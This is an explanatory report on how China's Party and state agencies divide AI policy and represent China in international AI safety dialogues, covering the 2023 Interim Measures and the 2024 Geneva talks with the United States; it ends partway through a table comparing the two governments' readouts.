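# China in International AI Safety Dialogues and the Agencies That Speak for It

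## How China makes policy and what an AI safety dialogue is

An AI safety dialogue is a meeting, or a series of meetings, in which people from different countries discuss the risks of artificial intelligence and how to manage them. Since 2023 China has sent officials from different parts of its government to international summits, talks with single governments, and sessions at the United Nations. A vice-minister of science and technology went to the AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) led the delegation that met American officials in 2024, and a vice premier went to the Paris summit in 2025. When China and the United States agreed in May 2026 to open a new government dialogue on AI, Matt Sheehan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, wrote *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the possible partners on the Chinese side. Answering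 that question requires some knowledge of how the Chinese state is organized.

### The Party and the state

The Chinese Communist Party and the government each have their own hierarchy, and the Party's ranks higher. This holds from Beijing down to small towns. A province's Party secretary, for example, outranks its governor, as the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026) explains. A Central Committee of 205 members sits at the top of the Party. Twenty-three of them form the Politburo, and seven of those form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's highest decision-making body. Xi Jinping, the Party's General Secretary since 2012, chairs the Standing Committee's meetings and sets their agendas. The committee meets about once a week, according to Asia Society's *Decoding Chinese Politics*.

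The government's top body is the State Council, a cabinet led by Premier Li Qiang, who is also the Party's second-ranking official. It oversees 21 ministries, three ministry-level commissions, the central bank and an audit office. The Party is supposed to make decisions and the government to carry them out, but the same people often do both, since each of the seven members of the Standing Committee also heads some other major part of the system.

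Party commissions connect the two hierarchies. A Party commission is a body of senior leaders that directs policy in one field and outranks the ministries. Some began as "leading small groups", which Xi later upgraded (Congressional Research Service, *China Primer*, 2024). Xi chairs most commissions but does not manage all of them closely, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*. Each commission has an office for its daily work, which may be part of an agency with other duties.

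The ministries share one rank, and an agency cannot give orders to another of the same rank. So the MFA can ask the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) to honor a promise that diplomats made abroad, but it cannot instruct it to. Nor does the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, escape the rule. For all its influence, it is one of the three commissions with a ministry's rank. (These commissions belong to the government. They are not Party commissions, despite the name.)

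### One institution with two nameplates

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator and main author of China's binding AI rules, belongs to both the Party and state hierarchies. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) traces how this happened. In 2011 the State Council set up a small office to police online content. It sat inside an information office that was itself the government name of a Party propaganda body. In 2014 the leadership merged the small office with the staff of a new Party leading group on cybersecurity, under Xi. In 2018 the Party raised that group to the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, and a State Council notice described the CAC as "a single institution with two nameplates", placed directly under the Party's Central Committee.

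The CAC uses its government name when it issues rules, meets foreign officials and punishes companies. In 2022, for example, it fined the ride-hailing firm DiDi 1.2 billion US dollars. It also has a Party name, under which it serves as the commission's office. Rogier Creemers, a China scholar at Leiden University, told Kuo (2023), in *In a League of Its Own*, that the commission brings together the heads of all the important Party and state bodies. Xi used to chair the commission, but Sheehan reports that Cai Qi, a member of the Standing Committee and Xi's chief of staff, now does.

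A foreign official who meets with the CAC is therefore talking to the staff of a Party commission, who have a short reporting line to the top leadership. How they use that access is unclear. As of August 2022, DigiChina could not find any report of the commission meeting, and the CAC, unlike most regulators, publishes neither its budget nor its internal structure. Since 2023, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) has also housed the office of a Party commission, in its case one on science and technology.

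### Fragmented authoritarianism

The American political scientists Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg gave the best-known account of what happens when a policy needs several agencies of equal rank. Their 1988 book *Policy Making in China* set out the thesis of "fragmented authoritarianism". Lieberthal restated it, with its limits, in his introduction to Lieberthal and Lampton's *Bureaucracy, Politics, and Decision Making in Post-Mao China* (1992).

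According to this argument, authority below the very top is divided by field among agencies that cannot command one another, so a project that touches several fields needs the consent of several agencies. The economic reforms of the 1980s deepened the division. Agencies and localities gained money outside the central budget, and officials fought harder for their proposals because they had less reason to fear a purge if they lost. Each agency ended up with something close to a veto, so agencies bargain with one another over policy.

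In his chapter of the same volume, David Lampton wrote that this happens when two or more agencies have roughly equal resources, none can do the job without the others or compel them to help, and none can get a senior leader to compel them. His example is the Gezhouba Dam. The Ministry of Communications, which was responsible for inland shipping, wanted more capacity in the dam's locks. It had little reason to limit its request, because the ministry for water and electric power had to pay the whole cost.

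Susan Shirk's chapter describes how such quarrels reach the leadership, through a procedure she calls management by exception. Agency representatives at each level decide by consensus. If they agree, the level above ratifies their decision. Otherwise the matter goes up a level. If the levels above cannot agree either, nothing happens or the Party leaders impose a solution. An agency holds out if it thinks its superiors would side with it. Otherwise it usually settles, because a reputation for stubbornness can end an official's career. The procedure saves the leaders a great deal of work as long as lower levels settle most disputes, but by the late 1980s they were settling too few. The State Council's standing committee was spending much of its two meetings a week on fairly minor disputes between ministries and provinces, and its secretary-general complained that a minority's objection could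 leave a problem unsolved for years.

Leaders do not always step in. According to Lampton, they may not know enough to decide, not care, be unable to enforce a decision, or disagree among themselves. Shirk adds that when leaders are divided, the agencies below them become more stubborn, because each can hope that a leader will back it.

The top leaders are still powerful under this theory. Lieberthal found that power above the ministries was extraordinarily concentrated, and that no rule or institution seriously limited what the top leaders could decide as a group. In practice, officials limited them by ignoring or working around vague or inconsistent orders, and by carrying out unwelcome projects slowly. On this account, officials carry out a clear order from a united leadership but start bargaining again when the order is unclear.

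Lieberthal acknowledged that the evidence was biased, because foreign scholars had interviewed mainly economic officials. The chapters on the army, education and personnel found far less bargaining. He concluded that bargaining was most likely where tangible resources were at stake, where both parties needed each other, and where the rules were unclear. Foreign affairs fell outside the six groups of agencies he mapped, so an international promise about AI only partly resembles the original cases. The resemblance is closest when a ministry has to spend money or give up control of something to keep the promise.

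Mertha (2009) argues in *Fragmented Authoritarianism 2.0* that the rules of Chinese policymaking stayed the same but more players took part. Officials on the margins of a policy, journalists and non-governmental organizations had learned to enter the bargaining, mainly by changing how an issue was described. In a dispute over a dam near the ancient irrigation works at Dujiangyan, the government emphasized the economic development of western China, while opponents recast the dispute as one about cultural heritage. Once that description took hold, the Cultural Relics Bureau, and through it the Ministry of Culture, had a legitimate reason to take part. Similarly, describing an AI risk as a matter of science, national security or online content favors one agency over another.

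Scholars disagree about how much of the thesis survives under Xi, who has greatly centralized power. An essay for the Japan Forum on International Relations reports that some think his reforms expose the model's limits and others want to replace it. Brødsgaard has proposed the term "integrated fragmentation", which puts more emphasis on the Party's role in holding the system together. The closest to direct evidence on AI is Sheehan (2023), *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, which traced the first AI rules back through the bureaucracy and found little sign that Xi had managed them in detail, although he does so in other fields. Xi set the direction and remained the final backstop while the ministries competed for influence beneath him, which is close to the 1992 account.

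Appointing a coordinator does not guarantee an end to the competition either. China Data Lab's *How China's State Council Coordinates Policy* examines the leading groups that the State Council uses to coordinate agencies. The paper classes a group's authority as high if a member of the Standing Committee led it, and estimates the rivalry among agencies from the policies they issued between 1999 and 2014. It finds that how well a group worked depended on how its authority and this rivalry interacted. The leader's rank and the strength of the agencies are therefore better guides to how well coordination will work than the coordinator's title.

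### Official talks, unofficial talks and safety institutes

In an official dialogue, or Track 1, serving officials represent their governments. What they say counts as their state's position, so they tend to say only what their superiors have cleared. An unofficial dialogue, or Track 2, brings together scholars, former officials and company staff. They cannot commit anyone, so they are freer to test an idea or argue over a technical detail.

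In China, people who take part in unofficial talks can be quite close to those who write the rules. Sheehan found that the CAC often drew on experts from think tanks attached to other ministries when it drafted AI regulations, and that some provisions originated in the work of academics. A Chinese professor at a Track 2 meeting may therefore help shape the next regulation, although a joint statement the professor signs does not bind the Chinese government.

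After an official meeting, each side usually publishes its own account, called a readout. A readout is good evidence of who attended and what the government wants the public to know, but poor evidence of what anyone conceded. Small choices, such as the order in which it lists the participating agencies, can be informative. The Chinese readout of the 2024 talks with the United States listed the MFA first. When the two sides' readouts differ, the difference often marks a point they failed to agree on or one that only one of them cared about.

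AI safety institutes became a new kind of participant in these dialogues. They are usually set up by governments, and they test advanced AI models and study their risks. Britain founded one in 2023 and the United States followed. The institutes are useful for diplomacy because their staff can compare testing methods without their governments first settling larger disputes. An institute need not be a regulator, and Britain's has no general power to keep a model off the market. In 2024 the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of these institutes. Sheehan reports that foreign contacts told China it would need its own institute to be considered for an invitation. China responded by forming an association of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA).

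### Safety, security and the word *anquan*

English speakers in this field usually distinguish safety, which concerns accidents and systems that behave in unintended ways, from security, which concerns attackers, spies and threats to the state. Chinese commonly uses one word, *anquan*, for both. Translating Xi's 2018 statement that China must make AI *anquan*, reliable and controllable, Sheehan rendered the word as "safe [or secure]" because either reading is possible. The same word appears in the name of the "security self-assessment" that Chinese companies must complete for their algorithms, so a translator could equally call it a safety self-assessment.

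The CAC uses *anquan* even more broadly. For years its main concern was what it calls "content security", meaning the political risk that AI might produce or spread material the Party does not want people to see. More recently, bodies under the CAC have used the word in a framework that also covers loss of control, the risk that an AI system acts in ways people can no longer direct or stop. The word can therefore refer to censorship, loss of control, or both, depending on the document.

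An English translation hides this ambiguity because it has to render *anquan* as either "safety" or "security". A reader who sees "AI safety" in a title may credit the Chinese drafters with a concern that came from the translator, while "security" can make a passage about technical failure seem to be about espionage. How often either word appears in translated Chinese documents is therefore weak evidence of what the drafters were concerned about. The risks that a document names, and the measures it requires against them, are much better evidence. If Mertha is right about the power of descriptions, the ambiguity may also be politically useful, because a science ministry, a censor and a police ministry can each find their own work in a policy on *anquan*.

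### What a full counterpart would have to do

A counterpart, in the sense that matters here, is a body that foreign governments can deal with on AI risk as China's representative. Suppose that China and another country wanted to agree that developers must test powerful models for some shared danger, such as help with cyberattacks, before releasing them. A full Chinese counterpart would have to do four things:

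1. Speak for the state. It would need the authority to state China's position, negotiate a text and accept it.
2. Judge technical questions. It would need people who can tell a useful test from a useless one, and who understand what a result means.
3. Obtain decisions from the leadership. When agencies disagreed, or when the other side made an offer that nobody had foreseen, it would have to get an answer from the top.
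4. Make agencies and companies comply. Developers would have to run the tests, and other parts of the government would have to refrain from undercutting them.

The tasks call for different strengths. Diplomats have the authority to negotiate but may know little about testing, while a laboratory with testing expertise cannot give orders to a ministry. Sheehan describes a persistent tension in China, where the people best placed to engage with Americans often lack real power at home and those with power often lack the experience or inclination to engage. A delegation can divide the work among several agencies, as long as someone in Beijing can settle their differences afterwards. Other governments also divide the work; the American delegation in 2024, for example, came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce Department.

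## How AI policy was divided among China's agencies, 2017 to 2023

The lead on AI policy in China changed hands twice between 2017 and 2023. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) held it until around 2020, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) took over. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the leadership reportedly asked the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) to coordinate the other agencies. Each agency kept much of its work after another took the lead, so today's division of duties largely reflects the problems that worried China's leaders at the time of each change.

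### The science ministry and the 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council issued the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. MOST led the work of carrying out the plan, and Sheehan believes it was probably also the main author. The plan's last chapter, available in English in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), describes how the work was to be organized. A leading group on reform of the science and technology system, which sat above the ministries, was to coordinate and supervise them and settle their disputes. MOST would do the daily work, housing an implementation office and running the large research programs with other departments. A committee of advisers would study long-range questions.

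The plan is mostly about building an industry. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes State Council documents of this kind as "wish lists" that signal political will and leave the concrete measures to the ministries. The State Council also wanted an early-warning mechanism for AI security, a shared platform for testing AI systems, and supervision of both the design and the use of algorithms. Officials were to focus on jobs in the near term and on social ethics in the long term. The plan also committed China to studying common international problems such as "robot alienation", a vague phrase that may refer to machines escaping human control. But it created no regulator to handle these issues.

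MOST's main policy tools were funding, plans and expert committees. A history of Chinese AI policy that Sheehan co-wrote (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025) describes the years up to early 2020 as heavy on investment and very light on regulation, with the CAC playing a marginal role.

MOST approached risk through ethics. In 2019 an expert committee linked to the ministry published eight principles, including that AI should be "secure/safe and controllable". In 2021 the committee added norms under which humans should keep control of AI and bear ultimate responsibility for it. The same year MOST published draft guidelines that called on universities, laboratories and companies to set up internal committees to review ethical questions. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a document based on that draft in March 2022, which showed that the ministry could get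 its ideas endorsed at the highest level. But the ministry still relied on companies and researchers to supervise themselves.

### The internet regulator moves in

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) became involved in AI because of the algorithms behind news feeds. In 2017 the Party turned against ByteDance, whose news and media apps used algorithms to select what each user saw, because this threatened the Party's ability to set the agenda for public discussion. Around the same time, the Party began to worry about deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, video and audio. In December 2020 the Central Committee called for measures to address both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

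Sheehan's 2023 study describes how the CAC turned such worries into rules. The agency pressed the Central Committee to take up its issues and, once the committee had approved one for regulation, wrote the draft. Other ministries signed the final version, which gave them a stake in the rule and added their enforcement powers to the CAC's.

The December 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms was the first major result. Much of it concerns content. For instance, platforms must manually adjust their lists of trending topics to match government priorities. As the idea moved through the bureaucracy, officials added other concerns, including protections for workers scheduled by algorithms. The rule also created the algorithm registry, where developers of algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must file a security self-assessment and information about training data and deployment.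 Some companies had to make more than five filings for a single app.

In November 2022 the CAC followed with a rule on "deep synthesis", a term that the technology company Tencent had popularized as a less alarming name for deepfakes. The rule requires labels on synthetic content and registration of users under their real names. OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC issued the rule.

By then the CAC had unusual legal powers for a body of its kind. According to NPC Observer (2023), a website that follows China's legislature, offices in its category are supposed only to assist the premier, but the CAC can issue and enforce rules. Its officials were slower to gain technical knowledge. When they first met companies to discuss the companies' filings, they reportedly understood so little of the technical detail that company staff resorted to metaphors. The Carnegie Endowment for International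 Peace thinks the regulators learned from this early experience which information was useful and which interventions were feasible.

### Three approaches in January 2022

MIIT, whose field is the industrial and commercial use of AI, worked largely through a think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT). In July 2021, CAICT and a research lab of the e-commerce company JD published China's first white paper on "trustworthy AI", a term that covers technical qualities such as robustness, lack of bias and explainability. That November, CAICT and a government-sponsored industry alliance issued their first certificates, for facial recognition systems.

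Sheehan (2022) concluded in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored* that three branches of the bureaucracy were pursuing different approaches to governing AI. The CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms and was concerned about their effect on public opinion. CAICT built tools to test and certify systems, with a focus on whether they were reliable and controllable. MOST promoted ethical principles and review boards, and its concern was the conduct of research and development.

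Sheehan judged that the CAC had a clear advantage because its approach was the most mature, it had the most political weight, and binding rules suited a leadership that was then cracking down on technology companies. MOST's reliance on voluntary ethics did not fit that crackdown. CAICT was moving quickly from principles to certificates, but MIIT's own leaders had not yet issued any policy on trustworthy AI. Sheehan also warned that officials could use certification to extract fees and favors.

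The agencies also needed one another, and Lampton expected agencies to bargain when they did. The CAC required companies to explain how their recommendation algorithms worked, but the tests for what counted as an explanation were more likely to come from CAICT. Many practical problems would show up first in the company ethics committees that MOST had encouraged. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies had signed a three-year road map for governing algorithms, which mentions both trustworthy algorithms and ethics committees. Sheehan thinks the CAC probably added these at the request of CAICT and MOST. He is inferring this from the wording, since the drafting was private, but it suggests that the agencies traded clauses more than they blocked one another.

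He also expected the balance of power among the agencies to shift. The CAC's expertise was in the internet, so rules for self-driving cars or medical AI might give a ministry such as MIIT a chance to take a larger role.

### The reorganization of 2023

In March 2023 the Party leadership reorganized several Party and state bodies, bringing science policy closer to the top. The *Reform Plan for Party and State Institutions* (2023), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, created the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party commission that MOST now serves. The commission decides on major strategies, sets national research tasks and coordinates civilian with military science. *Governance Restructuring of China's Science and Technology System* (Qian, 2023) describes it as the highest authority on science policy, with jurisdiction over MOST and a direct line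 to the Politburo. Ding Xuexiang, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, chairs the commission.

The same reform abolished the leading group on science and technology reform, which the 2017 plan had named to coordinate AI policy across the departments. The new commission took over the group's general subject, but the list of the commission's duties does not mention AI. The change came just as ChatGPT was making AI policy urgent, and no published document named a new coordinator.

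Observers disagreed about whether the reform had weakened MOST. CSET called it a weakened ministry, while Asia Society's *Beijing's Tech Restructuring Signals Enhanced Competition With the United States* predicted that it would become leaner but more powerful. Each description fits a different part of its work. MOST gave up operating tasks, and in October 2023 Trivium China's *MoSTly done* reported that it would hand its responsibilities for industrialization to MIIT. It gained a formal role as staff to a Party commission. People in China have told Sheehan that the ministry is now meant to be "the OSTP of China", after the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, although it has more say over research funding than the OSTP does. He finds that it has been less involved in domestic AI rules since the reform. A foreign government that wants to warn China's leaders about where AI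 is heading could reasonably take the warning to MOST, but MOST would not write any rule in response.

The reform also created the National Data Administration, under the NDRC, to coordinate data sharing and promote the use of data as an economic resource. The CAC, which had led on data until then and had focused on regulating it, lost some power to the new agency. The agency's first director came from the CAC, and Sheehan thinks this may have been a political compromise.

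### The Interim Measures for generative AI

ChatGPT alarmed the leadership because it showed that Chinese developers had fallen behind. The economy was also weak, having grown only 3.1 percent in 2022. The CAC nevertheless began with its usual approach. On April 11, 2023, acting alone, it published a draft rule that would have required providers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data. No company that trains a model on text from millions of websites could promise that. Scholars held roundtables and published proposals for softening the draft, and companies, especially Baidu, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

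The final version, called the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, carried seven signatures. The official text, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (2023), lists the agencies in this order:

1. The CAC wrote the draft. It also brought the system of security assessments and algorithm filings, which services able to influence public opinion must go through.
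2. The NDRC speaks for economic growth. It also has a large part in building the computing and data infrastructure that the Measures promote.
3. The Ministry of Education is responsible for schools and universities, where many people use these services and researchers develop them.
4. MOST covers research and development, including the training of models.
5. MIIT has the links to industry and, through CAICT and its standards bodies, does much of the technical work behind the CAC's rules.
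6. The Ministry of Public Security has the police, who handle violations that amount to public-order offenses or crimes.
7. The National Radio and Television Administration supervises broadcasting and online video, which models can now generate.

These contributions follow mostly from the agencies' wider mandates and are not listed in the Measures. Under Article 16, each agency supervises generative AI within its existing duties. The article also mentions the press and publication authorities, which did not sign the Measures.

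The final text was much milder than the draft. The draft would have required providers to guarantee the accuracy and diversity of their data, but the final text required only that they take effective measures to improve both. PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023), a client briefing, notes that the drafters also deleted a provision for fines, cited a law on scientific progress as an additional legal basis, and added articles encouraging innovation. The change of scope matters most for AI risk. The Chinese law firm Han Kun Law Offices (2023) pointed out that the Measures cover services to the public in China and exclude research and internal use. A company can therefore develop a powerful model and use it in-house without being subject to them.

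### Did shared authority slow the rules down?

The Interim Measures involved more agencies than the CAC's two earlier rules but took less time, so adding agencies does not always cause delay. The dates below come from Sheehan's 2023 study and, for the final version of the Measures, from the official text.

| Rule | Draft published | Final text | Days between | Agencies that signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
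| Recommendation algorithms | August 27, 2021 | December 31, 2021 | 126 | 4 |
| Deep synthesis | January 28, 2022 | November 25, 2022 | 301 | 3 |
| Generative AI | April 11, 2023 | July 10, 2023 | 90 | 7 |

Three rules are too few to establish a pattern, and the last was clearly the most urgent. Collecting signatures may have delayed the Measures. The CAC's own leadership meeting approved them on May 23, six weeks after the draft came out, and the joint order followed almost seven weeks later. But a delay of at most seven weeks in a three-month process is minor compared with the deadlocks that Shirk described in the 1980s.

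Several things made agreement easier. One agency led the drafting throughout, and it could reuse the registry and much of the deep synthesis rule, which left few new mechanisms to dispute. Unlike in the dispute over the Gezhouba Dam, no ministry had to pay for another's project. The leadership had also made its wishes known. The official answers to reporters' questions about the Measures, reposted by the Fushun Public Security Bureau as *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, begin by citing Xi's instruction to the Politburo to value the development of general AI, foster innovation and guard against risks. This fits Lieberthal's finding that officials carry out a clear order from a united leadership.

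The number of agencies may have affected the rule's content more than its timing. Qiao-Franco and van Beek report that MOST and MIIT generally favor lighter controls than the CAC does, and the NDRC's main concern is growth. Involving all three would be expected to soften a rule that the CAC had first drafted alone. But scholars and companies were also pushing for a softer rule, and the published record does not separate their influence from that of the three agencies.

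Other AI policies have moved more slowly. MOST published its draft on ethics reviews in July 2021, but the final regulation for AI came only in 2025, after MIIT had taken the lead. A general AI law has also stalled. The State Council included a draft in its legislative work plans for 2023 and 2024, but by April 2025 the law had become a lower priority. Qiao-Franco and van Beek attribute this to more pressing economic problems, so the stalled law is weak evidence that rivalry between agencies causes delay. However, the law would have been a chance to settle which agency is responsible for what.

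### The NDRC as coordinator

Before 2023 the NDRC's main role in AI policy was planning computing infrastructure, including a project to process data from eastern China in the country's west. Sheehan reports that after ChatGPT's release the leadership reconsidered how much to control technology companies and how much to encourage them, and apparently asked the NDRC to coordinate AI policy across departments. The choice made sense because the NDRC, often called a "super ministry", attracts talented officials and has considerable power over funding.

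The leadership never made the assignment formal or public, and Sheehan does not know exactly how the coordination works. He has heard, but could not confirm, that an NDRC vice-chair leads a working group with members from across the government. If so, the group's leader ranks far below the Standing Committee members whose leadership China Data Lab counted as a sign of high authority.

The other evidence is indirect. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace points out that the NDRC signed the Interim Measures second, and that the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence in China. But the order may partly reflect protocol. The education, science, industry and public security ministries appear in the same sequence in the 2021 road map for algorithms, which suggests a customary order in which the NDRC may simply come before them. The NDRC's signature is stronger evidence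 than its position, because the agency had not signed the road map or the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis.

The Carnegie history also describes an attempt to introduce "consistency evaluations", in which officials assess the likely economic effects of new regulations, especially on business confidence. These evaluations would allow the NDRC to object to another agency's rule before it takes effect. It is unknown how often anyone has used them on an AI rule.

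Sheehan contributed to both accounts, so they are not independent. Qiao-Franco and van Beek, who surveyed the same bureaucracy in April 2025, gave the NDRC no special role, listing it among the other ministries regularly involved in AI policy. They expected MOST and MIIT to gain influence as the government turned toward growth. Their account may be a little out of date, or they may have missed the NDRC's role because informal roles are hard to see from outside.

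Firmer evidence came in August 2025, when the State Council launched "AI Plus", a campaign to spread AI through the economy and society. Its targets include a usage rate above 70 percent for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*, the NDRC "shall strengthen overall coordination" of the campaign, so at least this part of its role is public. The document is mainly about adoption, but it also calls for systems to monitor AI technology, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, and for China to assess AI risks jointly with other countries. On paper, the NDRC therefore coordinates some work on AI risk too, although the text gives it no power to overrule the CAC.

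The NDRC therefore probably coordinates by convening agencies and pressing them to consider economic growth. There is little evidence that it can settle a safety dispute when an agency with its own access to the leadership disagrees.

### The security ministries and the division of work in 2026

Two security ministries are also involved in AI policy. The Ministry of Public Security runs the police and handles the law-enforcement side of AI regulation. It signed all three of the CAC's main AI rules between 2021 and 2023. The Ministry of State Security, China's foreign intelligence service, signed none of them, but Sheehan reports that it takes part in testing and evaluation related to cyber vulnerabilities. An agreement about models that can find and exploit software flaws would concern its work, but it is a difficult partner for foreign officials because spying is part of its job.

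In 2026 the CAC still leads on binding rules. Developers filed 238 generative AI services with the CAC in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. In March 2025 it and other regulators adopted rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. Over roughly the past two years, the CAC and the bodies under it have also begun to address psychological harm, cyberattacks that use AI, and the risks of AI agents, and its standards committee, TC260, has published risk frameworks that cover loss of control. The CAC therefore has more direct power over the testing of AI models than any other Chinese agency, but little experience discussing technical questions with foreign officials.

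MIIT has gained influence since 2022, as Sheehan thought it might, but so far it has done so by taking over ethics reviews from MOST rather than by displacing the CAC. MOST advises the leadership on science through the Party commission and funds major national projects. The Ministry of Commerce handles export controls.

The NDRC's reach has widened the most. The National Development and Reform Commission's *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026) lists the NDRC first among its issuers, but this shows little about its hold over other ministries, because two of its three co-issuers, the energy and data administrations, sit under it. A plan for international cooperation on AI, published at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, is more significant. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on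 AI* (2026), the NDRC issued the plan jointly with other departments, and it covers eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. The plan takes the NDRC, an economic planning agency, into diplomacy, where the MFA has an official titled coordinator for AI affairs.

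## The talks between China and the United States, 2023 and 2024

### Bletchley and Woodside

The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) represented China at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. Vice-minister Wu Zhaohui spoke at the opening session. According to *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organization Concordia AI, he called for stronger management of technological risks, for AI to remain under human control, and for developing countries to have a larger say in AI governance. Alibaba, Tencent and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also sent people.

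China signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories resolved to support international research on the safety of the most advanced models and to continue a global dialogue. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the declaration "a good start".

Wu's speech drew on the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier. The initiative calls on developers to make sure that people always control AI and supports discussing an international AI institution within the UN. Wu was a MOST official, but the initiative's lead author was the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The state news agency Xinhua's report from Bletchley, *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*, emphasized equality among countries and the needs of developing ones. It mentioned risk management but not human control.

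Biden and Xi met on November 15, 2023, at an estate in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The two sides described the agreement differently. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) said the talks were meant to address the risks of "advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) gave no purpose. Sheehan's section on AI in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) also described the Chinese statement as vaguer. That statement listed AI alongside subjects such as counternarcotics, on which the governments should cooperate through new or existing channels. American officials could therefore believe that China had agreed to discuss the dangers of the most powerful models, when Chinese officials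 could believe they had agreed only to talks about AI in general.

Sheehan also warned that China's leaders had sent mixed messages about whether the CAC or MOST would lead on AI abroad. He advised American officials to be clear about each agency's interests and abilities, and to exchange good practices before trying for binding agreements. When the talks took place six months later, neither agency led the Chinese side.

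### The delegations in Geneva

The governments announced the meeting with slightly different agendas. The White House expected the two sides to discuss how each understood and tried to address the risks of advanced AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", which allowed either side to raise any topic.

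American officials told reporters not to expect a joint statement from the talks. They said the two sides would compare their definitions of "risk" and "safety" and explain their domestic policies (Han, 2024, *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on ‘risks’*). Experts also doubted that the talks would produce a deal (Capelouto, 2024, *US and China’s AI talks likely won’t result in any deals*).

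The delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. The White House and the Chinese foreign ministry, whose account Geopolitechs translated in full, agree on who took part:

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Yang Tao, director-general of the Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs at the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MFA) | Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council; Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology |
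| Other government bodies | MOST; the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC); the CAC; the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | The Department of Commerce |
| Party body | The Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission | None |

China thus sent officials from most of the civilian agencies that shape its AI policy. The police, the Ministry of State Security, the armed forces and the Ministry of Commerce do not appear on the list. Without the armed forces and the security ministries, the delegation was poorly equipped to discuss military AI or cyberattacks in detail. The Ministry of Commerce's absence is a little surprising because China wanted to talk about export controls.

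Both governments listed MOST directly after the MFA and ahead of the NDRC. The NDRC's name had come before MOST's on the Interim Measures for generative AI. The new order may reflect MOST's part at Bletchley, but neither government explained it, and it is too little evidence to show which agency had more influence on China's position.

### Why a regional department led

Yang's department manages China's relations with the United States, among other countries. Both of his American counterparts held technology posts. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 talks, notes that the MFA also has a Department of Arms Control, which handles some AI matters, but that China did not choose it to lead. The analysis treats a government's choice of lead office for a dialogue as a signal of how that government sees the problem. On this reading, China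 saw the Geneva talks mainly as one item in its relationship with the United States, much as it had listed AI beside counternarcotics at Woodside.

China may have had ordinary reasons for choosing the foreign ministry department that handles relations with the United States. The talks came out of a summit between the two presidents, and that department was an obvious choice to follow up on it. Neither country chose arms control officials to lead its side. Putting the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in charge may also have been the easiest compromise, since the alternative was to decide between the Ministry of Science and Technology and the Cyberspace Administration of China. No published source explains how China made the choice.

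Yang's position as co-chair does not show that he decided what China would say. The Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which serves the Party's foreign policy commission, also sent representatives. Wang Yi is both director of that office and foreign minister, so Yang, who led the delegation, and the Party representatives answered to the same Politburo member. This gave the delegation quick access to top leaders on diplomatic questions but gave Yang no authority over the CAC or MIIT, whose work any promise about testing AI models would have affected.

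Analysts disagree about how much technical expertise was present at the talks. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) contrasts American technical experts, who wanted a detailed conversation about extreme risks, with Chinese foreign policy experts, who wanted relief from export controls. Asia Society writes that technical expertise was "sorely lacking" and that generalists from the diplomatic and national security staffs ran the channel. Singer's contrast fits the delegations' leaders better than the full delegations, because four of China's domestic agencies were present. But the two governments did not name the other participants, so the list of agencies does not show whether the CAC, for example, sent people who examine companies' model filings or people who handle its foreign contacts.

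### The two readouts

The governments issued separate readouts, and each emphasized its own concerns. The Chinese column below follows the official English version, CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024).

| Point | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Subject | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | The risks of AI, global governance and other issues of concern |
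| What AI should be | "Safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "Beneficial, safe and fair" |
| Development | AI should serve sustainable development in rich and poor countries | The two sides discussed how AI can promote economic and social development |
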